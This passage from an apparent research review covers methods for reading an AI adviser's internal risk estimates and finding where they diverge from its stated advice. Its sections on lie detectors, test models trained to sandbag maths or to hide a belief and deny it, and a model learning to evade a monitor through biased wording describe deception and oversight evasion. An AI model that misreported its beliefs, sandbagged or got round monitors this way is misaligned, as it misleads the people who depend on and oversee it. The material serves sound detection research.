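The labels for individual answers are still uncertain, because an opening that leans towards the good side could do so by chance. Reasoning also settles on a side early when there is no bet, and about a third of those openings leaned noticeably towards each side. With the bet, 70% leaned towards the good side and 7% away from it. The method also requires the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through it, which vendors of closed models may not offer.

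### Training a model to predict its own bias

It would be simpler for the firm to ask the adviser whether the commission had affected its answer. Models are unreliable on such questions, but training can help. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a role added to the model Qwen3.6-27B alongside its usual role of assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights, and training rewards it only for accurate answers about what the assistant does. Some training questions ask what the assistant will say next, and others ask how its behaviour would change if the prompt were different.

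The donation bet served as a test, and none of the training questions came from it. Given a question and the assistant's answer, the observer had to predict whether the assistant's answers would shift up, shift down or stay the same if the user added a note about a bet. Repeated sampling determined the correct responses. The observer had an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.803 for a version of the model trained to be honest in general. Across five tests of different kinds of misbehaviour, it averaged 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle.

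Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data about Qwen, averaged only 0.684 and 0.647. Sharing weights with the assistant therefore seems to matter. But the observer was trained only on visible behaviour, so it may have just learned to predict how this particular assistant behaves, rather than to read an internal estimate.

When the firm can swap the stakes itself, doing so is more direct than asking an observer for a prediction. An observer would be more useful when nobody knows what to swap, for instance when an agent comes across a conflict of interest in a long set of files. Its answers would still describe a tendency across many runs, so they would not show whether the commission had changed a particular forecast.

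The 0.890 is also an average of scores on two tasks, and the firm would need the harder one. In the easier task, the assistant has answered without a bet in its prompt, and the observer predicts how adding one would change the answers. In the harder task, the assistant has answered with the bet in its prompt, and the observer predicts how removing it would change the answers. Scores on the harder task were generally lower, because models are less likely to acknowledge a bias in an answer they have given than to predict one in an answer they have not yet given.

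## Checking a reading when the right answer is unknown

A comparison of the adviser's internal estimates under different stakes is only as reliable as the readings of those estimates. Nobody knows the right answer for the casting supplier, so researchers can't check the 20% reading directly. They use several indirect checks instead, but a wrong reading can pass any one of them.

A reading can fail in two ways. It may not be the adviser's estimate, which makes the reporting gap meaningless. Or it may be the adviser's estimate but far from the truth, so the gap is real but the estimate is a poor basis for a decision. Most of the checks catch only one of these failures.

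### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

The firm could fit a probe on suppliers that its staff can assess, then test it on harder cases whose outcomes are now known. This check assumes that the casting supplier differs from the test cases in much the same way as the test cases differ from the training cases.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran the classic experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using models whose mistakes they controlled. They trained eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 test models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, if it contained "Bob", to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only when its first digit was one too high.

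They then fitted probes to the activations from Alice's prompts. On those prompts, a probe could learn either which answer is true or which answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same. They differ on Bob's prompts, where the probes from the middle layers mostly followed the truth. The researchers measured success as

$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

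where the floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. For two sets, the floor and the ceiling were too close together to give a meaningful share. On the others it ranged from 40%, for science questions, to 92%.

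Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector to flag cases unlike the ones they had checked. They fitted it to the normal pattern of probe readings across layers on Alice's easy questions, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector would be useful to the firm, but this one may have responded partly to the name "Bob".

Later work has extended these results. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeated the Alice and Bob experiment on Mamba, a model with a different architecture, and again found that probes could predict the correct answer when the model's output was wrong. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, the probe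 for valid arguments had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on each of the 30 logical structures when the researchers left that structure out of its training. Transfer can also fail completely. When Jayabahu trained a model to lie to rivals about a secret number, the readings from a probe fitted on honest conversations were almost perfectly reversed when the model lied.

A probe that works on more than one subject and kind of prompt may still not be reading the adviser's estimate. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to predict which computer code an engineer will call correct. A probe that predicts human verdicts in this way would pass every test whose labels come from such verdicts.

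The probe might also be computing an estimate itself instead of reading the model's. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could recover the right answer to a sum when the model had given a wrong one. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have read the two numbers from the activations and learned to add them. A probe for default risk could likewise read a supplier's debts and cash and combine them in a way the adviser never did. It would then transfer well to any industry where debt matters, even though it wasn't reading the adviser's estimate.

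### Logical and probabilistic coherence

Coherence checks require no outcomes at all. Suppose the reading is 10% before the adviser sees a letter about an overdue loan. If the adviser expects such a letter from 60% of suppliers that will default and 10% of those that won't, the reading after the letter should be

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9} = 40\%$$

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models with medical records. They showed a model part of a patient's record, measured its probability of diabetes from the scores of a one-token answer, then revealed the rest and measured the probability again. They compared the second probability with the one implied by the model's other answers. The average squared difference was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B,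 and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others, which corresponds to typical differences of about 24 to 50 percentage points across the seven models. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability predicted the diagnosis less accurately after the model saw the full record than before.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the inconsistency may come from the method. One-token scores can be heavily skewed towards one answer, as with the logic model that always answered "YES". A failed coherence check can therefore mean that the reading is bad or that the model's estimates are inconsistent.

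In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models, including GPT-5, give coherent probability estimates. A model's estimate should equal the average of the estimates it would give after learning whether some further fact is true, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 30% chance that a parent company will support the supplier. If it puts the default risk at 6% with that support and 26% without it, its overall estimate should be 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 26% = 20%. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a conventional statistical model trained on the same data. Yamin and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the stated probabilities were insincere, since a decision maker can truthfully hold inconsistent beliefs.

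Probe readings have been more consistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) used the three-class probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. It measured how much adjustment the readings for pairs of statements needed to fit a single set of probabilities. The median adjustment was only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject. Some of that consistency may come from the training labels, which followed fixed logical rules.

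Their main aim was to measure how well a belief survives alongside everything else the model accepts. For each statement *P* that the probe classifies as believed, they take every other statement *x* that the model doesn't reject, and probe the sentence "Given *x*, *P*". The stability of *P* is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

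where *t* is the lowest reading among all the statements that count as beliefs. Suppose the adviser believes that the supplier will survive, and that there are 50 other statements it doesn't reject, such as "the supplier's largest customer is cutting its orders". If the reading stays above *t* with 35 of them, the stability is 0.7. The threshold is fairly lenient. With three classes, a statement can count as believed with a probability not much above one third.

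Across 12 models, a belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. Dies and colleagues then matched beliefs with similar probabilities and challenged the models about them repeatedly. The less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. So two suppliers with the same reading may not deserve the same confidence from the firm, because one of the readings might change sharply when the adviser considers another plausible fact.

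However, the same statements tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models. That could reflect something about how models organise beliefs, but Dies and colleagues acknowledge that it could also come from the wording of the statements or from the shared probing method. More generally, passing a coherence check shows that readings behave like probabilities, which the firm needs before it can subtract them from anything, but it doesn't show that those probabilities are the model's own.

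### Agreement with the adviser's own choices

An estimate should also be consistent with the adviser's decisions that depend on it. To check this, the firm could ask the adviser, in separate conversations, to set payment terms or decide how many spare castings to keep. The firm doesn't need to know the adviser's preferences exactly, but it has to assume that they stay the same from one supplier to the next.

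Yamin and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The first is whether choices move in a consistent direction as the estimate rises. For example, an adviser passes if it recommends larger deposits for suppliers with a reading of 20% than for those with a reading of 5%, whatever cost it assigns to a default.

The second test is that the estimate should contain everything the adviser's choices reveal about the outcome:

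$$P(\text{default} \mid \text{estimate, choice}) = P(\text{default} \mid \text{estimate})$$

Suppose the firm looks at past suppliers with a reading of 20%. If 10% of the suppliers the adviser recommended defaulted, and 30% of the suppliers it advised against defaulted, the adviser had information that the reading did not include. If 20% of both groups defaulted, the reading passes. This second test requires known outcomes, so the firm can run it only on past suppliers.

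Yamin and colleagues applied both tests to probabilities that models stated in words. Four model versions assessed patients for four conditions and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the second test, though the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by 5 to 6% on average for GPT-5 (with high or minimal reasoning) and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the first test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one failed.

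Pal and colleagues found much larger discrepancies when they asked models to bet on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. They told each model the market's probability and instructed it to bet in line with its own beliefs. Each model bet on the side favoured by its stated or one-token probability at most 79% of the time, and some GPT models usually bet on the other side.

Learning the market's probability cannot easily explain this. A model that gave an event a 60% chance might sensibly lower its estimate to 50% on learning that the market's was 40%, but it should still bet that the event will happen. In Smolin and Wilder's later tests, a single number per case predicted the most capable models' answers well, which suggests that newer models are more consistent.

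The result can also depend on how researchers take the reading. In another test, Pal and colleagues told models their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.585 when the researchers measured its confidence by repeated sampling, but 0.039 when they used the scores of its answer tokens. The firm could use a check like this to choose between two ways of reading the same adviser.

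Yamin and colleagues say that passing the test is closer to failing to disprove the estimate than to proving it, and that a sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. A probe that predicted defaults as well as the documents allow could also pass, even if the adviser had never made that estimate, because the adviser's choices could not improve the probe's predictions.

### Changing the reading and watching the behaviour

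Researchers can also edit the activations so that the reading changes, which tests whether the adviser uses what the probe has found. Yang and Jia (2025) did this in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, a study of retraction, in which a model takes back a wrong answer immediately and unprompted. They collected wrong answers that three small open models gave to requests such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept only the cases where the model's replies to separate questions, such as where that politician was born, showed that it had the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

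The models retracted at most 26% of these answers. Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on ordinary quiz questions and applied it just after each answer. The probe was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct but predicted much better whether the model would retract it. They concluded that the probe measured a momentary belief. While answering, the model usually represented its answer as right, even though its stored knowledge implied otherwise. The timing of a reading therefore matters for the firm. If researchers read the adviser's activations just after it writes "5%", they may find 5%, even if the adviser would arrive at 20% when asked about the supplier's debts one by one.

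Yang and Jia then calculated the average difference between the activations for right and wrong quiz answers, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of their answers, and pushing them towards "right" reduced retraction to nearly zero. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, and it is stronger still because the difference came from quiz questions unrelated to retraction.

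But the direction might not represent belief specifically. Pushing models towards "wrong" also made them continue writing instead of stopping after the answer. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped there 74% of the time without the push and 0.2% of the time with it. Yang and Jia interpret this as the first step from doubt to retraction, but a direction that meant "check this" might have a similar effect.

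If the reading measures the adviser's estimate of default risk, editing the adviser to raise the reading should affect what depends on that risk and little else. Suppose an edit raises the reading from 20% to 40%, and the adviser's stated risk rises from 5% to 12%. If the adviser also asks for a larger deposit but its forecast of delivery times stays the same, the reading probably measures default risk. If every forecast gets worse, the reading may measure general pessimism about the supplier. Researchers should also try a random edit of the same size, in case any disturbance has these effects.

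The most misleading result would come from a direction that represents the advice the adviser is about to give. Editing that direction would change the recommendation very reliably without changing the estimate of default. The deposit is useful for detecting this because the adviser sets it in a separate conversation, where it isn't about to recommend anything.

### Forecasts that resolve later

Some forecasts come true or fail soon enough to score. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), AI agents answer questions as if on a past date, using only information published before then. The firm can do the same with old accounts, as long as the outcomes came after the adviser's training ended. It can also test the reading on events in the next few months, such as missed payments or late deliveries, if it assumes that a reading that works for those also works for default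 within three years.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compared them with a forecaster that always gives the overall frequency of the event. The paper also splits the score into three parts:

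$$\text{Brier score} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is a version of calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate groups in which the event occurs at different frequencies. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

A good overall score can hide an expensive fault, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* warns. Consider a probe's readings for 100 past suppliers, 12 of which defaulted:

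| Reading | Suppliers | Defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The Brier score is 0.037, about a third of the 0.106 that a constant forecast of 12% would get. But with the gains and losses assumed earlier, the firm should sign only when the risk is below 10%. If it trusted the readings of 5%, it would gain $1.7 million from the 17 suppliers that survived and lose $2.7 million on the three that defaulted.

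To test whether the probe's reading or the adviser's stated risk is more accurate, the firm needs past cases where the two disagreed. Suppose it finds 40 suppliers for which the adviser stated a risk of about 5% and the probe read about 20%. If eight of them defaulted, that result would be about 270 times as likely under a 20% risk as under a 5% risk. If five defaulted, it would be only 2.5 times as likely.

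Comparing a reading with outcomes tests how accurate the reading is, but not whether it matches the adviser's own estimate. If the adviser forecasts badly, even a perfect reading of its estimate will score badly.

### Planted beliefs

Researchers can train a belief into a test model so that they know what a reading should show. A common method is to generate documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true, and to train the model on them. The firm's researchers could train a copy of the adviser on documents in which an invented foundry is close to bankruptcy, give the copy a reason to recommend the foundry, and check whether the probe's risk estimate is still high.

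This only works if the model comes to believe the invented facts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that it helped most for the training documents to be consistent with those facts and state them directly. Realism and the apparent credibility of the sources mattered much less. Smith and colleagues point out that training on documents sometimes failed in that study, particularly for implausible beliefs. Planting facts through the prompt seems to be weaker. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models specially trained to accept such facts still abandoned them under repeated challenges more readily than models trained on documents about each fact.

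Researchers can also test whether a planted belief affects a model's reasoning on other questions. Sturgeon and colleagues asked their character-trained models questions whose answers depended on one of the character's false beliefs. Both training methods produced models that talked like the character, but the models reasoned from the false belief 34.5% of the time after training on example answers and 70% after fuller character training.

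Even a successful test is better evidence for the method of fitting probes than for any particular probe. Training can change how a model represents truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted new probes after each kind of training. If researchers do the same with a copy of the adviser, a successful test shows that their method works on the copy, but they have to assume that it also works on the original.

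### The AI Security Institute's test models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports the most thorough test with planted beliefs so far. It first reviews seven families of existing test models and finds limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have led it to believe the claim or to produce the words as a reflex.

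They therefore trained 13 new test models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, covering seven kinds of hidden behaviour. One kind of model makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English. Another acts on a hidden belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

To create each model, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and collected the base model's responses to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the responses. The researchers then trained the base model on them without the prompt, leaving out any response whose written reasoning didn't clearly show the belief.

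They also checked some of the models on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation of a sentence in which the speaker had gone to a bakery. The French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models' answers reflected their belief in 60% of such cases for the older version of Qwen and 78% for the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

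For comparison, the researchers used system prompts to make 31 ordinary open models lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They tested three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Two are probes, one reading activations across the response and the other reading them at the model's answer to "Did you lie?". The third checks for an unusual pattern in the model's scores for "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives the median results.

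| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the response | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These results matter for the firm because a bias from post-training resembles trained lying more than following an instruction to lie. The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. Much of its failure therefore came from a misplaced threshold, which the researchers had set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary responses. A better threshold would help, but choosing one requires examples labelled as lies.

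Cooney and colleagues also gave an ordinary model the same gender secret in a system prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model, so training seems to have caused that probe's decline. The other two detectors were close to chance even with the prompt, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from training or a prompt.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, did best on the trained models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had built those models to reveal their beliefs in their reasoning, which gave this detector an advantage.

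The study also casts doubt on some earlier results. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest responses. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies. Cooney and colleagues also had a model recheck the labels in part of an earlier benchmark, and its labels differed for 34% of the answers marked as lies.

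### Why verifying a belief is circular

To show that a test model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes, which Cooney and colleagues admit is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore only use test models whose beliefs show up in their written reasoning or in their behaviour on other tasks. An adviser whose estimate never showed up anywhere might be the most dangerous, but researchers could not include it in such a test. Making a belief visible to one method might also make it easier for other methods to find, which would make every detector look better than it is.

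Smith and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025 and concluded that researchers lack the labelled examples they need. Their main concern is strategic deception, in which a system acts because of what it expects someone else to believe. A detector that works on instinctive deception, such as an opossum playing dead, may not work on strategic deception, such as a poker player bluffing.

One of their examples is close to the supplier case. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised explicit mentions of nationality, so the model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured groups more critically. The model might have planned to fool the monitor, or it might have developed a habit of harsh wording without being aware of the reason. Distinguishing between these explanations would require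 further experiments, such as changing what the model is told about its audience.

Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Labels based on written reasoning are reliable when a model openly describes its plan, but they mark every unspoken deception as honest. Researchers still have to check planted beliefs, using much the same methods as for any other belief. A detector trained on simple lies might well work on strategic ones, but nobody can show this without confirmed examples of strategic lies.

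The firm doesn't need to know whether the adviser understates suppliers' risks out of habit or as part of a deliberate plan, because the habit would cost it just as much. But it still needs evidence about the adviser's estimate, so the circularity remains a problem.

### What the checks would justify for the casting supplier

Suppose the reading of 20% passes every check the firm can run. How much that means depends on which wrong explanations the checks could have exposed:

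| What the 20% might really be | Checks it could pass | Check most likely to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The usual default rate for foundries | Coherence | Ranking foundries against each other |
| A forecast the probe works out from the accounts | Transfer, coherence, choices, outcomes | Editing the activations |
| A credit analyst's likely opinion | Transfer, coherence, choices, editing | Defaults that surprised analysts |
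| General pessimism about the supplier | Choices | Editing, if unrelated forecasts also change |

Checks that share a weakness provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks. Suppose a correct reading passes each of four checks 90% of the time and a wrong one passes 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, passing all four multiplies the odds that the reading is correct by 3⁴, or 81. If they all miss the same errors, passing all four may provide little more evidence than passing one, which multiplies the odds by 3. Starting from even odds, the firm would be about 99% confident in the first case and about 75% confident in the second. The firm should therefore prefer one check of each kind to several versions of the same check.

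Even modest confidence in the reading could change the firm's decision. Suppose the true risk is either the stated 5% or the 20% from the reading, and the firm should sign only if the risk is below 10%. The expected risk passes 10% once the firm gives the reading more than a one-in-three chance of being right. At even odds the expected risk is 12.5%, and signing loses $25,000 on average. A review that settled the question would then be worth up to $25,000, because half the time the firm would learn that the risk is 5% and could sign a contract worth $50,000 on average.

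Cooney and colleagues distinguish between a weak hope for lie detectors, that they will be one useful tool among several, and a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far out of reach for current methods. A detector that meets the weak hope would give the firm enough reason to pay for a review or ask the supplier for a guarantee, but the firm would need one that meets the strong hope to accuse the adviser of concealing a 20% risk.

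## What training away the bias does to the internal signal

Suppose the 20% reading for the casting supplier passes the firm's checks, and the developer retrains the adviser to remove the bias. Afterwards, the adviser's stated risks match the probe's readings. The retraining may have worked, but the reporting gap can close in four different ways:

- The recommendation moves to the estimate. The adviser now states a 20% risk and advises against signing.
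- The estimate moves to the recommendation. The adviser still says 5%, and its internal estimate has also fallen to 5%.
- The estimate survives, but the old probe no longer reads it. The adviser says 5% and still represents the risk as 20%, but retraining has rearranged its activations, and the probe fitted beforehand now gives low readings for every supplier.
- Only the wording changes. The adviser now states a 20% risk but calls it manageable and still recommends signing.

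| | Stated risk | Old probe | Refitted probe | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5% | 20% | 20% | Sign |
| Recommendation moves | 20% | 20% | 20% | Don't sign |
| Estimate moves | 5% | 5% | 5% | Sign |
| Old probe fails | 5% | 5% | 20% | Sign |
| Only the wording changes | 20% | 20% | 20% | Sign |

After retraining, the stated risk equals the old probe's reading whichever outcome occurs, so we can't use the difference between them to tell which one did. The firm gets better advice only if the recommendation changes. Real training can also produce a mixture of these outcomes.

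### Telling the outcomes apart

The developer needs to keep a copy of the original adviser, because most of the useful tests compare the two versions.

The simplest test is to fit a new probe on the retrained adviser's activations, using the same past suppliers as before. If the new probe reads 20% where the old one reads 5%, the activations still contain the information and the old probe has stopped working. A probe can also calculate a risk from the accounts by itself, so the developer should also check whether the adviser still asks this supplier for a deposit that suits a 20% risk.

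The developer can also apply the old probe to the new adviser and the new probe to the old one, and compare each result with that of a probe fitted and tested on the same version. It should do this separately for the document tokens and for the last token before the answer, since retraining may change the signal at only one of these positions.

Researchers can test which activations the adviser's answer depends on by exchanging them between the two versions. Suppose the original outputs 5% and the retrained version outputs 20% on the same prompt. Researchers copy the retrained version's activations for the supplier's accounts into the original at one layer and let the original finish. If it still outputs 5%, but outputs 20% when they copy the activations for the question instead, this suggests that the retraining mainly changed how the adviser answers the question. However, the difference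 may have arisen in how the adviser processes the accounts, because the activations for the question already contain information from the accounts by that layer.

Swapping who earns the commission can show that the bias has moved from the adviser's stated estimate to its recommendation. This has happened if the adviser states 20% in both conversations but recommends signing only when its developer earns the commission. The test would miss an estimate that retraining had lowered to 5% in both conversations. To detect that, the developer would have to compare the 5% with the original adviser's 20%. Because retraining could also have corrected a bad estimate, the developer would then have to test both versions on past suppliers to see which is more accurate.

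### Truth directions before and after post-training

Much of the evidence comes from ordinary post-training, because developers of several open models have released versions from before and after it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and the final assistant.

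They fitted difference-of-means probes for truth on five sets of simple statements and tested them on a sixth, rotating through all six sets. Probes fitted to the base model were 81% to 99% accurate on the final Llama assistant's activations, depending on the set, and probes fitted to the assistant were 82% to 99% accurate. The two kinds never differed by more than 4 percentage points on the same set. For statements about cities, the base model's probe was more accurate on the assistant (96%) than on the base model (81%).

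The base model's truth direction could also change the assistant's answers. Du and colleagues added or subtracted it to switch the assistant's verdicts between "TRUE" and "FALSE", and it worked about as well as the assistant's own direction. The effects differed by at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

Directions do not always transfer like this. The researchers ran a similar experiment with the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. Adding the Llama assistant's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless test requests, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8. Post-training had changed refusal, as intended, while the representation of simple facts stayed mostly the same.

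This is encouraging for a developer that wants to correct an adviser's statements without disturbing its estimates. But post-training doesn't reward an assistant for misjudging which country a city is in, so it was unlikely to change these representations. It may change the representation of a supplier's default risk if it rewards optimism about suppliers. Du and colleagues also found that copying the base model's representations of facts into the assistant almost always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. They concluded that post-training keeps the old representations and adds new ones, which a probe fitted beforehand could miss.

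### Encoding and readout

Laubrock measured both the readout and the encoding, meaning what a model represents about a text, in six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and in their post-trained versions. The task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote each German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries.

The information was easy to find. Probes had a median sensitivity (*d*′) of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. Classifiers that only counted words did as well or better, so the probes were not evidence of any special insight in the models. That matters little here, because a model that has read the whole text and still answers at chance is failing to use information available even from word counts.

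Many of the models' own answers were close to chance, and some ranked the texts backwards. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering sensitivity by 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. For a model that starts at chance, a fall of 0.34 lowers the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The largest falls were much bigger, such as Gemma 3 12B's drop from 1.64 to 0.68 on textbook summaries. The average fall was similar across three wordings of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 combinations got worse with all three.

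Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Including 16 labelled examples in the prompt usually helped, so a mistaken idea of what AI writing looks like explains part of the problem. But the examples helped base models too, and in all five direct comparisons the post-trained version was still worse than its base model.

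Post-training also changed how models used a stated frequency. Telling a model that 80% of the texts were by AI, instead of 20%, should raise its log-odds for "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. The size of the shift depended on the wording, and post-trained models also gave more extreme scores in general. If a firm tells its adviser how often foundries default, the adviser could overreact in a similar way, which would open a gap even if it assessed the accounts as before.

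### What the exchange of activations showed

Laubrock then swapped activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. The table shows the sensitivity of Apertus's answers on textbook summaries when each version received the other's activations at layer 16 of 32.

| Activations copied from the other version | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
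| The text being judged | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| The question and answer cue after the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Copying the text's activations between the two models made almost no difference. Copying the activations after the text restored the fine-tuned model's ability and destroyed the base model's. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. However, the base model with copied activations did worse than either original version, so mixing the two models' activations has effects of its own.

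Fine-tuning also changed some of Apertus's early processing of the text. A hybrid with its first 8 layers from the base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one judged at least as well as the base model. Copying the text's activations in layers 2 to 12 into the base model carried over 22% to 46% of the difference, although by the middle of the network the difference had moved to the question and answer cue. In OLMo 2, copying the text's activations carried over none of the difference at any layer.

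The probes showed a similar pattern. Moving a probe between the base and final versions lowered its sensitivity by at most 0.15 on average at the tokens of the text, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last token before the answer in the upper third of the layers. Refitted probes could still detect authorship there, but in four of the six model families their sensitivity fell by about 0.4 to 0.9 on at least one type of text.

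Researchers often take their readings at the last token. A developer that applied the old probe there could easily conclude that retraining had erased the adviser's estimate, even though much of it was still readable with a new probe or at the tokens of the accounts. But many of the probes on the text were already at the highest sensitivity the test could measure, so they could not have revealed a small loss.

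### When fine-tuning repairs an answer

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock used 748 pairs of true and false statements, for which the maximum measurable sensitivity is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Probe, final | Answers, base | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
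| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

A probe could separate true from false almost perfectly in every version. Four of the base models' answers reflected this information poorly, and post-training largely or completely fixed them. The firm wants this outcome, where the answer moves towards what the model already represents. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their figures are less reliable. On a set of varied facts, where the base models' answers were already close to the probes, post-training changed little.

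Even here, supervised fine-tuning changed the representation. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, probes fitted on affirmative statements ranked the negated ones backwards, with sensitivities of −1.28 and −1.43. They seem to have detected whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, probes fitted in the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, with sensitivities of 0.69 and 3.05.

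The exchange of activations also showed that fine-tuning changed how the models encoded the statement. At layer 12, copying only the statement's activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into its base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The highest figures for the other three models were 45%, 23% and 19%. So the fine-tuned OLMo 2 encoded a negated statement in a way that its base model's upper layers could already use. A developer whose adviser gives better answers after training cannot assume that the training changed only the readout.

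### Two thousand examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why the two tasks went in opposite directions. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, but none to judge whether a text was written by AI. To test whether training examples can set the direction of an answer, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 judgements of German news articles.

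The added examples had correct labels in one condition, stereotyped labels in a second (the more formal texts were marked as AI), and random labels in a third. A fourth condition used the same articles but asked about their topic. The table gives the sensitivity of the resulting models' answers.

| Test texts | Nothing added | Correct labels | Stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
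| Other news articles | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
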